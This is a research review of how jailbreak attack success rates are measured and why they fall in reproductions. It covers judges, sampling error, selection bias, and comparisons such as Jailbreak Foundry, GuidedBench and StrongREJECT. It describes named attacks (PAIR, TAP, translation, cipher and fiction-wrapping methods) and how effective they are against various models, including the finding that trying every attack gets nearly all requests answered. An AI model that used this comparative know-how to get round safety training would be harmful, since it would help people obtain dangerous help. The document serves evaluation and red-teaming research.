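# Why reported jailbreak success rates fall when others reproduce them, and whether they can be corrected

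## What an attack success rate measures and what counts as reproducing it

A jailbreak is a prompt or procedure that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse, such as one for help with a crime. Researchers publish jailbreaks so that others can study the weaknesses behind them. They usually report the strength of each one as an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of test requests on which the attack worked. People use the ASR to rank attacks, compare the safety of models, and check whether a new defence helped.

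An attack success rate can be hard to determine. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 for 43% of the requests. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this and found the answers "generally vacuous or incoherent". Much of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as a success. The first team's annotators accepted a response if it was on topic and engaged with the request, while the second team wanted information that an attacker could use.

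### The parts of the measurement

Measuring an attack success rate starts with a set of harmful requests. The popular AdvBench set has 520, and Souly and colleagues counted 24 that ask how to make a bomb. Many teams test on only part of a set. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) list evaluations on 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests and complain that authors often document their choice of requests poorly or not at all.

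The ASR also depends heavily on the settings of the attack and of the target model (the model under attack). Beyer and colleagues ran one well-known attack, an automated search for text to append to the request, against one small Llama model from Meta. They varied only the template that wraps the user's message, the numerical precision of the model, and the filter on which characters the search may use, all of which a careful researcher could reasonably set either way. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. When they also left out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, the ASR dropped to 47%.

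The attempt budget is the number of tries the attacker gets on each request. The judge decides whether a response counts as a success, and may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. The choice of judge alone can decide the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put translated requests to three small open models and got success rates of 96.0% with a phrase list and 2.7% with a language model that looked for specific, convincing answers. Finally, a rule combines several attempts into one verdict per request, often by counting the request as a success if any attempt passes.

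Nguyen and colleagues write that version as a formula. Take n requests and allow up to K attempts on each. Let J(i, t) equal 1 if the judge accepts the response to request i on attempt t, and 0 if not. Then

ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n, where sᵢ = 1 if J(i, t) = 1 for at least one attempt t ≤ K, and sᵢ = 0 otherwise.

An ASR is a share of requests, and it is also a share of responses only when K is 1. A larger K gives every request more chances to count as a success. The translation paper's best-known figure, 79%, comes from counting a request as a success if any of four languages worked.

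*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the ASR a team computes as an estimate of the quantity of interest, an underlying probability of success. To define that probability, a team has to specify a population of requests, the conditions of the attack, and a correct criterion of success, which the judge only approximates. Few papers spell these out. Without them, a claim that a reported rate is "too high" has no clear meaning, because the probability it should match is undefined.

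### Four things people call reproduction

Machine learning researchers define reproducibility in different ways. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, call work reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same result, replicable if the same analysis of new data does, and robust if a different analysis of the same data does. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) defines replicability as another team getting similar results with its own code and possibly different data. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) separates "dependent" reproduction, which uses the original code, from "independent" reproduction, which uses a reimplementation. A team that rewrites an attack and runs it on the original requests has tested robustness,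 replicability or independent reproducibility, depending on which paper's definitions it uses. For jailbreaks, it is easier to ask which parts of the original experiment the second team kept than to choose among these terms.

At one extreme, a reproduction changes nothing and reruns the original code. A lower success rate then suggests chance, an unrecorded setting, or a change the provider made to the model without renaming it. An equal rate doesn't establish that the original result was right. Pineau and colleagues note that the original code may contain mistakes, which a rerun would repeat. The rerun also uses the same judge, so if the judge counted useless answers as successes the first time, it will do so again.

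A matched reproduction keeps the original requests, target model, settings and success rule, as far as they are known, but often uses newly written code. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 30 attacks this way, using language-model agents to turn each paper into a program, and its rates differed from the published ones by an average of only +0.26 percentage points. New code can introduce errors, however. For five of the attacks, the study compared programs that the agents wrote from the paper alone with programs that they wrote after also reading the original code. The mean ASR was 66.5% without the original code and 86.3% with it, against 77.0% in the original papers. Access to the code added 48.6 points for one attack with a lot of supporting machinery. A team working only from those five papers would have reported an average fall of about ten points because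 of faults in its own programs.

Fang and colleagues sent an attack back for a second round of repairs if its success rate came out more than ten percentage points below the published rate, but they had no such rule for attacks that came out above it. This biases their average upwards, though probably not by much, since only six of the 30 attacks got the extra round.

In a standardised re-evaluation, the second team tests many attacks with the same requests, target models and judge. Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreaks on 313 requests of their own against three models, and most scored well below the figures in the papers that introduced them. Their score is an average grade for usefulness between 0 and 1, so it is not in the same unit as the original success rates. This design is good for comparing attacks with one another, but its results are hard to interpret as a test of the original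 claims. The requests, the judge, the target and the code may all have changed at once, so it is unclear which of them lowered the score.

Finally, someone may test an attack on a new target model. One attack in the *Jailbreak Foundry* set, in which a second language model keeps refining the prompt, had a published success rate of 94% on GPT-4o. Fang and colleagues got 86% in their matched run and 0% on the later GPT-5.1. The 0% result matters to anyone defending GPT-5.1, but it is not evidence against the 94% published for GPT-4o. It also can't be used as a general discount for newer models, because rates on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94% across the 30 attacks.

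### Sampling error

Two flawless measurements of the same attack would still differ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating the test requests as a random draw from a much larger population of requests that the team could have used. If each request ends in success or failure, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate in that population, is

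standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

for a measured rate p on n requests. Take a rate of 80%. On 50 requests the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, and on the full 520 of AdvBench it is 1.8. A 95% interval reaches about two standard errors either way, which gives 69% to 91% in the first case and 77% to 83% in the second. If two teams each draw their own 50 requests, the standard error of the difference between them is 8 points, so a fall from 80% to 70% is well within what chance produces.

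The formula gives intervals that are too narrow for small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true rates and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The formula fails completely when the measured rate is 0% or 100%, and jailbreak papers do report rates of 100%. An attack that succeeds on 50 requests out of 50 gets a standard error of zero, which would mean perfect certainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an old alternative that still gives reasonable results near 0% and 100%. For 50 out of 50, it runs from about 93% to 100%.

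Related requests increase the error further. If a model answers one question about bombs, it will probably answer the next, so 24 such questions carry less information than 24 unrelated ones. Miller found that allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test. The increase for AdvBench is probably smaller, but 1.8 points is probably still too low.

Part of the noise in a success rate comes from which requests are in the test, and part from which response the model gives to each one. In an example from Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the choice of questions accounts for a third of the variance (the square of the standard error) and the variation in responses for two thirds. A team that reuses the original requests resamples only the responses. According to Beyer and colleagues, most jailbreak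 evaluations also make the target produce its most probable text at every step, which removes nearly all of the variation in responses. If the original test happened to use 50 easy requests, a matched reproduction will therefore get a similarly inflated success rate.

### Bias, selection and shrinkage

A larger test reduces noise but not bias, which is error in a consistent direction. If a judge wrongly counts one failed response in ten as a success, an attack that never works will score about 10% with one attempt per request, whether the test has 50 requests or 50,000.

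Choosing which results to report, publish or read based on how they came out turns noise into bias. Beyer and colleagues observe that most attack papers give results for one chosen configuration, typically the one with the highest ASR that the available resources allow. Suppose ten variants of an attack all have a true rate of 80%, and each is tested on its own 50 requests. The best of the ten will show about 88% on average. Nobody has cheated, but the top score is partly due to luck, and statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse.

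If the team tests the winning variant again on fresh requests, it should expect a success rate of 80%. This is regression to the mean. After an extreme first measurement, the second tends to be less extreme because the luck behind the first does not carry over. The attack has not become weaker, and the rate would be expected to drop even if the developer of the target model had fixed nothing.

Shrinkage is a statistical method that corrects for this in advance by pulling an estimate towards a group average or towards zero. The noisier the estimate, the further it is pulled. One of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend includes a mild form of shrinkage. It assumes, before seeing the data, that every rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. A perfect score on 50 requests becomes 98.1%, and a perfect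 score on 520 becomes 99.8%. This method pulls estimates towards 50% by default, but the average of comparable attacks would usually be a more sensible target.

### A breakdown of the reported rate

All of this fits into one line of bookkeeping:

**reported rate = rate in the setting of interest + change of question + judging error + selection bias + sampling noise**

The setting of interest is the one the reader cares about, such as one attempt per request against a model that a company is about to release, with success meaning useful help towards harm. Change of question is the difference between the true rate in that setting and the true rate under the paper's own requests, target model, attempt budget and definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another, where both figures can be accurate and the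 comparison still worthless. Judging error is the amount the judge adds to or removes from the rate by misapplying the paper's own definition. Selection bias is the average excess that comes from picking high results, and sampling noise is the chance variation that remains. The terms can affect one another. For example, a team that tunes its attack against a lenient judge will tend to select attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

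The fall between a first and a second measurement is the difference between two such sums, so whatever they have in common cancels. A matched reproduction keeps the same question and, where possible, the same judge, so errors of those kinds do not affect the comparison. A standardised re-evaluation usually changes both. Fang and colleagues could therefore find almost no average fall, and Souly and colleagues large ones, without either team being wrong. A faulty reimplementation counts as a change of question by the team making the second measurement, because it has measured a weaker attack than the one in the paper.

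Statisticians built shrinkage methods to correct the last two terms. These methods use the size of the noise and the spread of results across a group, and some also model how the results were selected. A lenient judge or an easier set of requests can raise every rate in the group without showing up in the noise or the spread, so correcting for the judge or the requests requires other evidence, such as human labels on the responses or a new run under the conditions that matter.

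## How far reported rates fall in reproductions and re-evaluations

The most direct test so far found almost no fall on average when someone else measured published jailbreak rates, despite their reputation for falling. The large falls come from re-evaluations in which the second team also changed the requests, the target model or the judge, and some rates in those re-evaluations were higher than published.

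### Thirty matched reproductions

The direct test is *Jailbreak Foundry*, which Fang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They took 30 text-only attacks from 26 papers. One language-model agent turned each paper into a detailed plan, a second wrote the program, and a third compared the program with the plan line by line. The agents could also read the original code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the paper for the other eight.

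Most papers report many rates, so the team tried to reproduce the one for the most recent GPT model in each paper's main results table. This is a good rule because it ignores how high the rate is. Choosing each paper's highest rate would have biased the results toward a fall through the winner's curse. The team used each paper's own requests, attack settings and success rule, and its judge where feasible.

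The published rates average 84.0% and the reproduced ones 84.3%. Fourteen attacks scored higher in reproduction than in their original papers, fourteen scored lower, and two scored the same. The differences run from −16 to +20 percentage points, and 18 of the 30 are within five points. Fang and colleagues give the mean absolute difference, which ignores direction, as 5.7 points, but three of the differences they print (for QueryAttack, RTS-Attack and TrojFill) don't match the rates beside them. Recomputing from the rates gives 5.9. Their mean signed difference of +0.26 points is correct. The table shows 13 of the attacks, with recomputed differences.

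| Attack | Target model | Original code | Published rate | Reproduced rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | GPT-4o | yes | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| JailExpert | GPT-4 | yes | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
| ReNeLLM | GPT-4 | yes | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| PAIR | GPT-4 | yes | 62.0% | 64.0% | +2.0 |
| QueryAttack | GPT-4 | yes | 82.2% | 84.0% | +1.8 |
| DeepInception | GPT-4 | yes | 41.6% | 42.0% | +0.4 |
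| GTA | GPT-4o | yes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| RTS-Attack | GPT-4o | yes | 96.2% | 92.0% | −4.2 |
| TAP | GPT-4o | yes | 94.0% | 86.0% | −8.0 |
| MAJIC | GPT-4o | no | 94.5% | 86.0% | −8.5 |
| TrojFill | GPT-4o | yes | 97.0% | 87.5% | −9.5 |
| SCP | GPT-4 | no | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | GPT-4.1 | yes | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

A six-point gap in a single reproduction means little. If an attack's true success rate is 84%, two flawless tests that each use their own 50 requests would differ by about six points on average. Tests that use the same requests should differ less, but chance probably still explains a good part of the scatter.

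The mean is more informative. If the 30 differences are independent, its standard error is 1.5 points, and a 95% interval runs from about −3 to +3. An average fall of ten points is therefore very unlikely for attacks like these under this procedure, but a fall of two or three points is still possible. Rates fell by 3.2 points on average for the 15 attacks with published rates of at least 90%, and rose by 3.7 for the other 15. This pattern isn't visible in the overall mean, but it can be used in a regression.

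### Why the average may be too kind to the original papers

The extra round of repairs favoured high rates. It covered only the six programs that had fallen more than ten points short, and the team kept a repair only if the new rate was at least as high as the old one. Fang and colleagues report that the mean gap for these six narrowed from −16.2 to −7.6 points, raising the mean of all 30 by 1.7 points. The final rates in their main table imply a narrower gap of −5.7, which would make the increase 2.1 points. Without the repairs, the overall result would have been a fall of between 1.5 and 1.8 points.

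The repairs probably fixed real faults, but departures from a paper can also raise the rate, and those went unrepaired. Fang and colleagues attribute SATA-MLM's gain of 20 points partly to stronger retries, which reduced the number of invalid responses. The rebuilt program is therefore a better attack than the one in the paper, and its gain offsets falls elsewhere in the average. Without the six attacks that moved by more than ten points in either direction, the mean change is −1.2 points.

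A smaller issue is how technical failures are counted. Under the coding agent's instructions, a request is excluded from the calculation if a call to a language model still fails after several retries. The stated purpose is to keep broken runs from distorting the rate. But if an original team counted such requests as failed attacks, the reproduction gets a slightly higher rate from the same behaviour.

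Where the team kept a paper's original judge, that judge's errors affected both the reported and reproduced rates, so they cancel out of the comparison. The near-zero average difference therefore doesn't show that 84% of the requests produced useful help for an attacker. The team substituted GPT-4o for the human judges used in three papers. Success rates for those attacks changed by −6.0, −4.2 and +2.0 points, but three cases are too few to show anything about human judges.

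The result is also limited because the study excluded white-box attacks, which need access to a model's internal calculations and may be harder to reproduce. For one well-known white-box attack, *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published success rates of 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7% on the same set of requests and target model.

Finally, the 30 attacks came with code more often than usual. The 22 attacks with original code gained 2.0 points on average, and the eight without it lost 4.5. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 382 papers on jailbreaks and two related topics and found public code for 44%. Reweighting the two groups to that share gives an average fall of about 1.6 points. This estimate is rough because the survey covers more than attacks and ends in November 2024.

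These adjustments overlap, so adding them up would double-count some points. Together they could plausibly turn a rise of a quarter of a percentage point into a fall of a few points, but they can't explain falls of 50 points or more, at least for attacks that work through text alone.

### When the reproduction is at fault

A second team may get a low rate because it built a worse attack. The clearest evidence is the five-attack comparison described earlier. Programs written from the paper alone averaged about ten points below the published rates, and access to the original code added 20 points.

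Two attacks account for nearly all of the shortfall in the programs written without the original code. GTA reached about 51% against a published 100%, and SATA-MLM about 53% against 68%. The other three came within one percentage point of their published rates or exceeded them. GTA and SATA-MLM both add many supporting components to the central idea, and a paper rarely specifies every default, retry and output format for these. A paper usually gives enough detail to reproduce an attack that is little more than a template.

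The 20-point benefit from code is probably larger than is typical, because the team chose the five attacks partly for their large gains in the main experiment. The 6.4-point gap between attacks with and without code in the full set of 30 may be closer to the typical value, but the eight attacks without code had an average published rate of 90%, so they had less room to rise.

Reproduced rates also depend on the skill of whoever reads the paper. When Fang and colleagues replaced only the language model that writes the plan, using Kimi-K2.5 instead, GTA's success rate dropped from 100% to 46%. With no planning step, it was 94%, so the weak plan apparently misled the coding agent. For a simpler attack, the same replacement raised the rate by 2.8 points. Anyone who saw only the 46% might reasonably conclude that the original paper had exaggerated.

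Checking a reproduction's code against the original helps, but even a close match can produce a different success rate. Fang and colleagues audited four attacks on eight criteria, including the order of steps, the prompts and the stopping rule. TrojFill scored 15 out of 16 for fidelity, yet its success rate was 9.5 percentage points below the one in its paper. ReNeLLM scored 13 out of 16, and its rate was 13.5 percentage points above. ISA had the largest fall of all, although its core logic already matched the reference code, according to the repair notes. The team suspects details such as message formatting and limits on response length.

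A matching success rate doesn't prove that the program is right, since two errors can cancel out or a different attack can happen to work equally well. *Paper2Skill* (2026), which describes another system for turning attack papers into tools, argues that faithfulness to the paper should be checked separately from attack success. *Jailbreak Foundry* checks more than the success rate for only a handful of its 30 programs.

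Having the original code does not guarantee an identical rerun either. Chu and colleagues tested the code of 31 safety benchmarks, the standard sets of requests and scoring programs that other papers use. Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run each one, with a limit of four hours for setup and debugging, and the study kept the better outcome. Of the 31 benchmarks, 39% ran without modification. Among the 12 jailbreak benchmarks, the share was a third, which rose to two thirds after the testers made repairs. The most common faults were mismatched versions of software libraries and missing file paths.

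These repairs can change the experiment. When OpenAI changed the interface of its software library, code written for the old version stopped working. One tester rewrote the calls according to OpenAI's migration guide, and the other wrote wrappers or altered the library itself. Both versions ran, but two papers that made these different repairs would report results on the same benchmark with no sign that their software differed. Chu and colleagues did not measure how much such differences change success rates, so they are a plausible cause of falls, but the size of their effect is unknown. They also tested benchmark code, not attack code, which may be in better or worse condition.

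### The same programs on ten target models

After the matched runs, Fang and colleagues ran all 30 programs against ten target models. They used AdvBench requests and a GPT-4o judge throughout, and kept each attack's own settings. The mean success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 74.5% on GPT-4o and 71.4% on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-14B. It was 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B.

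These are the same programs that matched their papers' reported rates. A team that tested them only on GPT-5.1 and compared the result with the published average of 84.0% would report a fall of about 55 points. On GPT-OSS-120B the fall would be 75 points. Some of the fall comes from moving the attacks to a common judge and set of requests. But within the grid only the target changes, and the success rate is still 49 points lower on GPT-5.1 than on GPT-3.5-Turbo.

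The fall for any particular attack would also be hard to predict. Half of the 30 attacks never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, but one succeeded on 82% of requests and another on 51%. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, even the weakest attack succeeded on 50% of requests.

The ranking of attacks also changes with the target model. On GPT-4, attacks that refine their prompt in response to the target's answers had an average success rate of 71.5%, against 45.0% for attacks that try many independent variants. On GPT-5.1, the refining attacks averaged 26.8% and the others 50.9%. One group has only six attacks and the other five, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

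### GuidedBench and its stricter score

*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the lowest rates in the literature. It surveys 37 jailbreak papers, most of them highly cited or from leading conferences. Most of these papers judged success with a phrase list or a language model given only general instructions. Huang and colleagues argue that these methods make errors because they don't specify what a successful answer to a particular request would contain.

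They therefore wrote a separate marking scheme for each request. They started with 1,823 requests from six existing sets and kept or rewrote 200. Each request had to be specific enough to have a clear answer, and still harmful after small changes in wording. Every target model also had to refuse the 180 requests in the main set when asked directly. Each scheme lists the things and actions that an answer must contain to help an attacker, with an average of 4.3 scoring points. Six safety experts reviewed the schemes.

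A language model then checks which points the response contains. If the scheme for request i has gᵢ points and the response meets mᵢ of them, the reported rate over n requests is

GuidedBench rate = (m₁/g₁ + m₂/g₂ + … + mₙ/gₙ) / n.

All points have equal weight. Huang and colleagues call the result an ASR, but it is an average share of points rather than a share of requests.

One team tested ten attacks against five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The best attack, AutoDAN, had an average success rate of 29.5%, which the paper contrasts with earlier claims of more than 90% for some methods. AutoDAN is a white-box attack, so its average covers only two small Llama models. Of the six attacks the team could run on all five models, the best averaged 19.7%. Six of the ten attacks averaged below 13%.

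Part of the gap between 90% and 30% comes from the change of scale. A response that contains two of four required points scores 0.5 here, but a yes-or-no judge might well count it as a full success. Huang and colleagues found that scores above zero were fairly evenly spread, so those scores would average roughly 0.5 to 0.6. A rate of 29.5% would then mean that about half of the requests produced at least one required point, and the best attack might score 50% or more on the same responses under a lenient yes-or-no rule.

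The choice of requests lowers the rates further, because an attack gets no credit here for requests that the target would have answered anyway. The team also graded only the first 512 tokens of each response (about 400 words), so answers with a long preamble may lose points.

The rest of the gap comes at least partly from judging errors in the earlier papers. Huang and colleagues collected responses that had failed in one of five recognisable ways and counted how often each judge labelled them as successes. One of the judges comes from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, and another from the paper that introduced the PAIR attack. StrongREJECT is the grader that Souly and colleagues built.

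| Judge | Agrees, then refuses | Gives only general advice | Restates the request | Garbled text | Misunderstands the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 8% | 36% | 88% | 74% | 73% |
| List of agreeing phrases | 85% | 62% | 34% | 45% | 66% |
| HarmBench | 31% | 13% | 64% | 36% | 22% |
| StrongREJECT | 22% | 25% | 17% | 11% | 39% |
| PAIR | 17% | 10% | 17% | 15% | 12% |
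| GuidedBench | 6% | 9% | 5% | 4% | 7% |

The phrase lists do very badly. The list of refusal phrases accepts 88% of responses that only restate the request, because they contain no refusal. The language-model judges do better, but all except the GuidedBench judge accept at least a tenth of the responses in every column.

One can't subtract these percentages from a published rate, because they describe only responses that had already failed in one of the five ways. The effect on a whole evaluation depends on how common such responses are. Another language model sorted the responses into the five groups, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the responses did contain some harmful information. However, two experts who labelled 700 responses agreed with the GuidedBench judge on 97% and 95% of them, and with each other on 93%.

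Judging errors can also make a published rate too low. Responses to PAIR often include safety warnings and educational framing, and Huang and colleagues found that earlier language-model judges sometimes misclassified such responses as harmless. So replacing a weak judge won't necessarily lower every attack's rate.

### Three attacks under different procedures

Re-evaluation can also produce high rates. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with the same first author as *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, tested 17 attacks on eight target models with 160 requests. Average success rates ranged from 12% to 85%. GPT-4 judged the responses and was told to reject those that only rephrased the request. Its verdicts matched human labels on about 95% of a sample of 640.

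The requests were much easier than those in GuidedBench. With no attack, the eight models successfully answered 41% of these requests on average, and 86% of those about political activities. On two of the Llama models, the average attack succeeded less often than the unaltered request. Some attacks garble or disguise a request so heavily that a small model no longer understands it, so a request the model would have answered counts as a failure.

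Three attacks appear in both *Jailbreak Foundry* and GuidedBench, and Chu and colleagues also tested two of them. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4 models clearly show the effect of the procedure.

| Attack | Published rate and target | Fang and colleagues, same target | Chu and colleagues, GPT-4 | Huang and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 62.0% (GPT-4) | 64.0% | 80% | 14.7% |
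| TAP | 94.0% (GPT-4o) | 86.0% | 71% | 8.9% |
| DeepInception | 41.6% (GPT-4) | 42.0% | not tested | 4.9% |

The matched reproductions range from 8 points below the published rates to 2 points above them, and the re-evaluations range from 85 points below to 18 above. The fall therefore comes from standardised re-evaluations, mostly those with hard requests, strict scoring or a more resistant target. PAIR, however, succeeded more often in Chu and colleagues' tests than in the paper that introduced it, perhaps because GPT-4 answered 38% of their requests without any attack and they allowed up to 50 rewrites of each request.

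TAP's drop from 94.0% to 8.9% reflects new requests, another version of GPT-4, a different judge, partial credit and a new run of the attack, and their effects can't be separated using these figures. Nguyen and colleagues came closer to isolating one cause. The translated requests described earlier were one of eight attacks they ran on the same three small models, without trying to reproduce the original scores. Across all eight, the mean success rate was 68.3% with the phrase list, 26.8% with the stricter language model, and 20.0% with a trained classifier. The procedures also differed in which response they counted when an attack produced several for one request. But most of the gap of more than 40 points must come from the judges, because the attacks, requests and target models were the same.

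## Judges that count failed attacks as successes

How far a judge distorts a success rate depends on its error rates and on how often the attack really works. The same judge can greatly overstate the success rate of a weak attack and understate that of a strong one.

### How judges decide

The simplest judge is a word list. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses one as its primary metric for about 215,000 responses. A response counts as a success if it has at least ten characters, doesn't begin with an error or a block notice from the provider, and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. This check is free and always gives the same result for the same response. But it doesn't use the request, which is why such lists counted restated requests and garbled text as successes in the GuidedBench test. It can also count a real success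 as a failure if the response apologises before complying.

*JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark, compared judges and found that a word list agreed with people only 56.0% of the time. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a word list and GPT-4 with the majority vote of three experts on 100 responses. Of the responses that the experts considered failures, the word list counted 53.2% as successes and GPT-4 counted 4.8%. Each missed 13.2% of the real successes.

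Some judges are classifiers trained on labelled examples. HarmBench's is a Llama 2 model that takes a description of the harmful behaviour and the response, then outputs yes or no. It catches most refusals, but in the GuidedBench test it also counted many responses that restated the request as successes. Moderation filters are trained to detect toxic content, so they can flag a toxic response that doesn't answer the request and miss a dangerous answer written in neutral language.

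The third kind of judge is a general language model with written instructions. Some instructions ask for a single overall verdict, which can favour responses that sound cooperative and stay on topic. StrongREJECT's instructions ask whether the response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. With the last two ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

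where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A vague response scores low even if it never refuses. But a detailed and plausible response with false information can still score well, and the instructions tell the judge to choose the higher rating when unsure.

### The failed reproduction behind StrongREJECT

The paper on translated requests illustrated its result with a response in which GPT-4 seemed to start giving instructions for a bomb, but printed only the beginning. Souly and colleagues sent GPT-4 the same translated request and printed three complete responses. All three opened much like the published one, then gave only generic advice, such as to plan the design, gather materials and test the result. A reader who saw only the opening could easily have called it a success. But one request isn't enough to correct the 43% success rate in the original paper.

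To test judges more broadly, the team collected responses to 60 requests under 17 attacks. Few of the attacks worked on the three ordinary target models, so the team added Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its refusals. Five paid labellers rated how useful each response would be to someone with the harmful goal, and the team rescaled the median rating to run from 0 to 1. The $2,500 budget ran out after 1,361 responses.

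The table compares nine judges with these human scores. Bias is the judge's average score minus the human average. Rank correlation is 1 if the judge and the labellers put the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo in the same order, and −1 if the orders are opposite.

| Judge | Bias | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| Language model asked whether the response refuses | +0.354 | −0.291 |
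| PICT (language model, harmful content by category) | +0.232 | 0.101 |
| GPT-4 Judge (language model, harmfulness rating) | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| PAIR (language model, policy violation rating) | +0.152 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, written instructions | +0.012 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.023 | 0.900 |

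Part of the word list's bias comes from its yes-or-no scale, which forces it to give 1 to a response that people scored 0.5. But the HarmBench classifier also answers yes or no, and its bias was close to zero. The word list was also useless for ranking attacks. With only 17 attacks, its correlation of −0.394 isn't clearly different from zero, but it is far below the 0.8 or more of the best judges.

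A judge with a small bias can still make many errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. On responses that people scored above zero, the HarmBench classifier was off by 0.239 on average. StrongREJECT also had an advantage, because the same team wrote its instructions and the labellers' guidelines, both of which stress usefulness.

The team used StrongREJECT to rescore 37 attacks on its full set of requests. On GPT-4o, the best attack averaged 0.74, the second best 0.55, and none of the others exceeded 0.40. But choosing the highest-scoring attack separately for each request gave 0.95 on GPT-4o, 0.99 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.96 on Llama 3.1 70B. These figures are probably a little high, because choosing the highest of so many scores favors those that the judge mistakenly set too high. Even so, an attacker willing to try every attack could get a useful answer to nearly every request.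 The exaggerated claims for individual attacks were therefore no reason to think the models were safe.

### Attacks that make the answers worse

Souly and colleagues suspected that word lists do badly because the attacks that break refusals also damage the answers. They ran the 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model that seldom refuses, so differences in score mostly reflect the quality of the answers. The attacks that best suppressed refusals in ordinary models tended to get worse answers from Dolphin. The same pattern appeared when they applied the attacks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. However, they measured refusals by word matching, which counts garbled text as a non-refusal. An attack that garbles responses will therefore look good at suppressing refusals and bad at producing answers, so part of the pattern comes from how they measured refusals.

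Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the need to judge harmful content by using questions with known answers. They trained or instructed Llama models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then used eight attacks to get past the refusals. They define the jailbreak tax as

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under attack) / normal accuracy,

where accuracy under attack covers only the questions that the model did answer. The tax reached 92% on mathematics. PAIR was among the most damaging attacks, perhaps partly because it rewrites the question. Attacks that filled the prompt with examples, or retrained the model, cost very little accuracy.

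In another test, the team reworded mathematics problems to sound harmful, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's safety training would make it refuse them. PAIR and a related attack got the model to answer more than 99% of the problems, but accuracy dropped by up to 26%. Unlike Souly and colleagues, the team found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and the loss of accuracy. This makes it hard to lower a success rate to account for poor answers without checking the answers.

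Larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones, but later evidence from other models suggests that stronger models do lose less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 attacks on Anthropic's models with five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its maximum reasoning effort. Opus lost only 2% under one automated attack. Much of the trend arises because 19 of the 28 attacks disguise the request with a cipher, and stronger models are better at decoding ciphers. For each attack, the team also used the best of ten ways of asking, as a determined attacker might.

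If stronger models give better answers under attack, fewer of their non-refusals should be useless, so lenient and strict judges should disagree less about them. Zhu and colleagues did not test this. Multiple-choice questions may also understate the damage, since a preliminary experiment on a longer, multi-step task found an average loss of 40%.

### Recent comparisons of judges

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks, and translating the requests ranked first under one judge, with a 96.0% success rate, and last under another, with 2.7%. The judge that gave the lower rate was a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. A trained classifier also ranked translation first, at 62.7%. The team read the 50 responses from the target model Vicuna that an automatic scorer had selected for the classifier. In 31 of them, Vicuna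 had only translated the request back into English.

The classifier was stricter than the language model on other attacks, however. It scored DeepInception, which wraps the request in fiction, at 0%, while the language model scored it at 37.3%. For an attack based on persuasion, the figures were 6.7% and 52.7%. Nobody had checked this language-model judge against human labels. The same model also wrote the persuasive prompts, which may have raised that attack's score.

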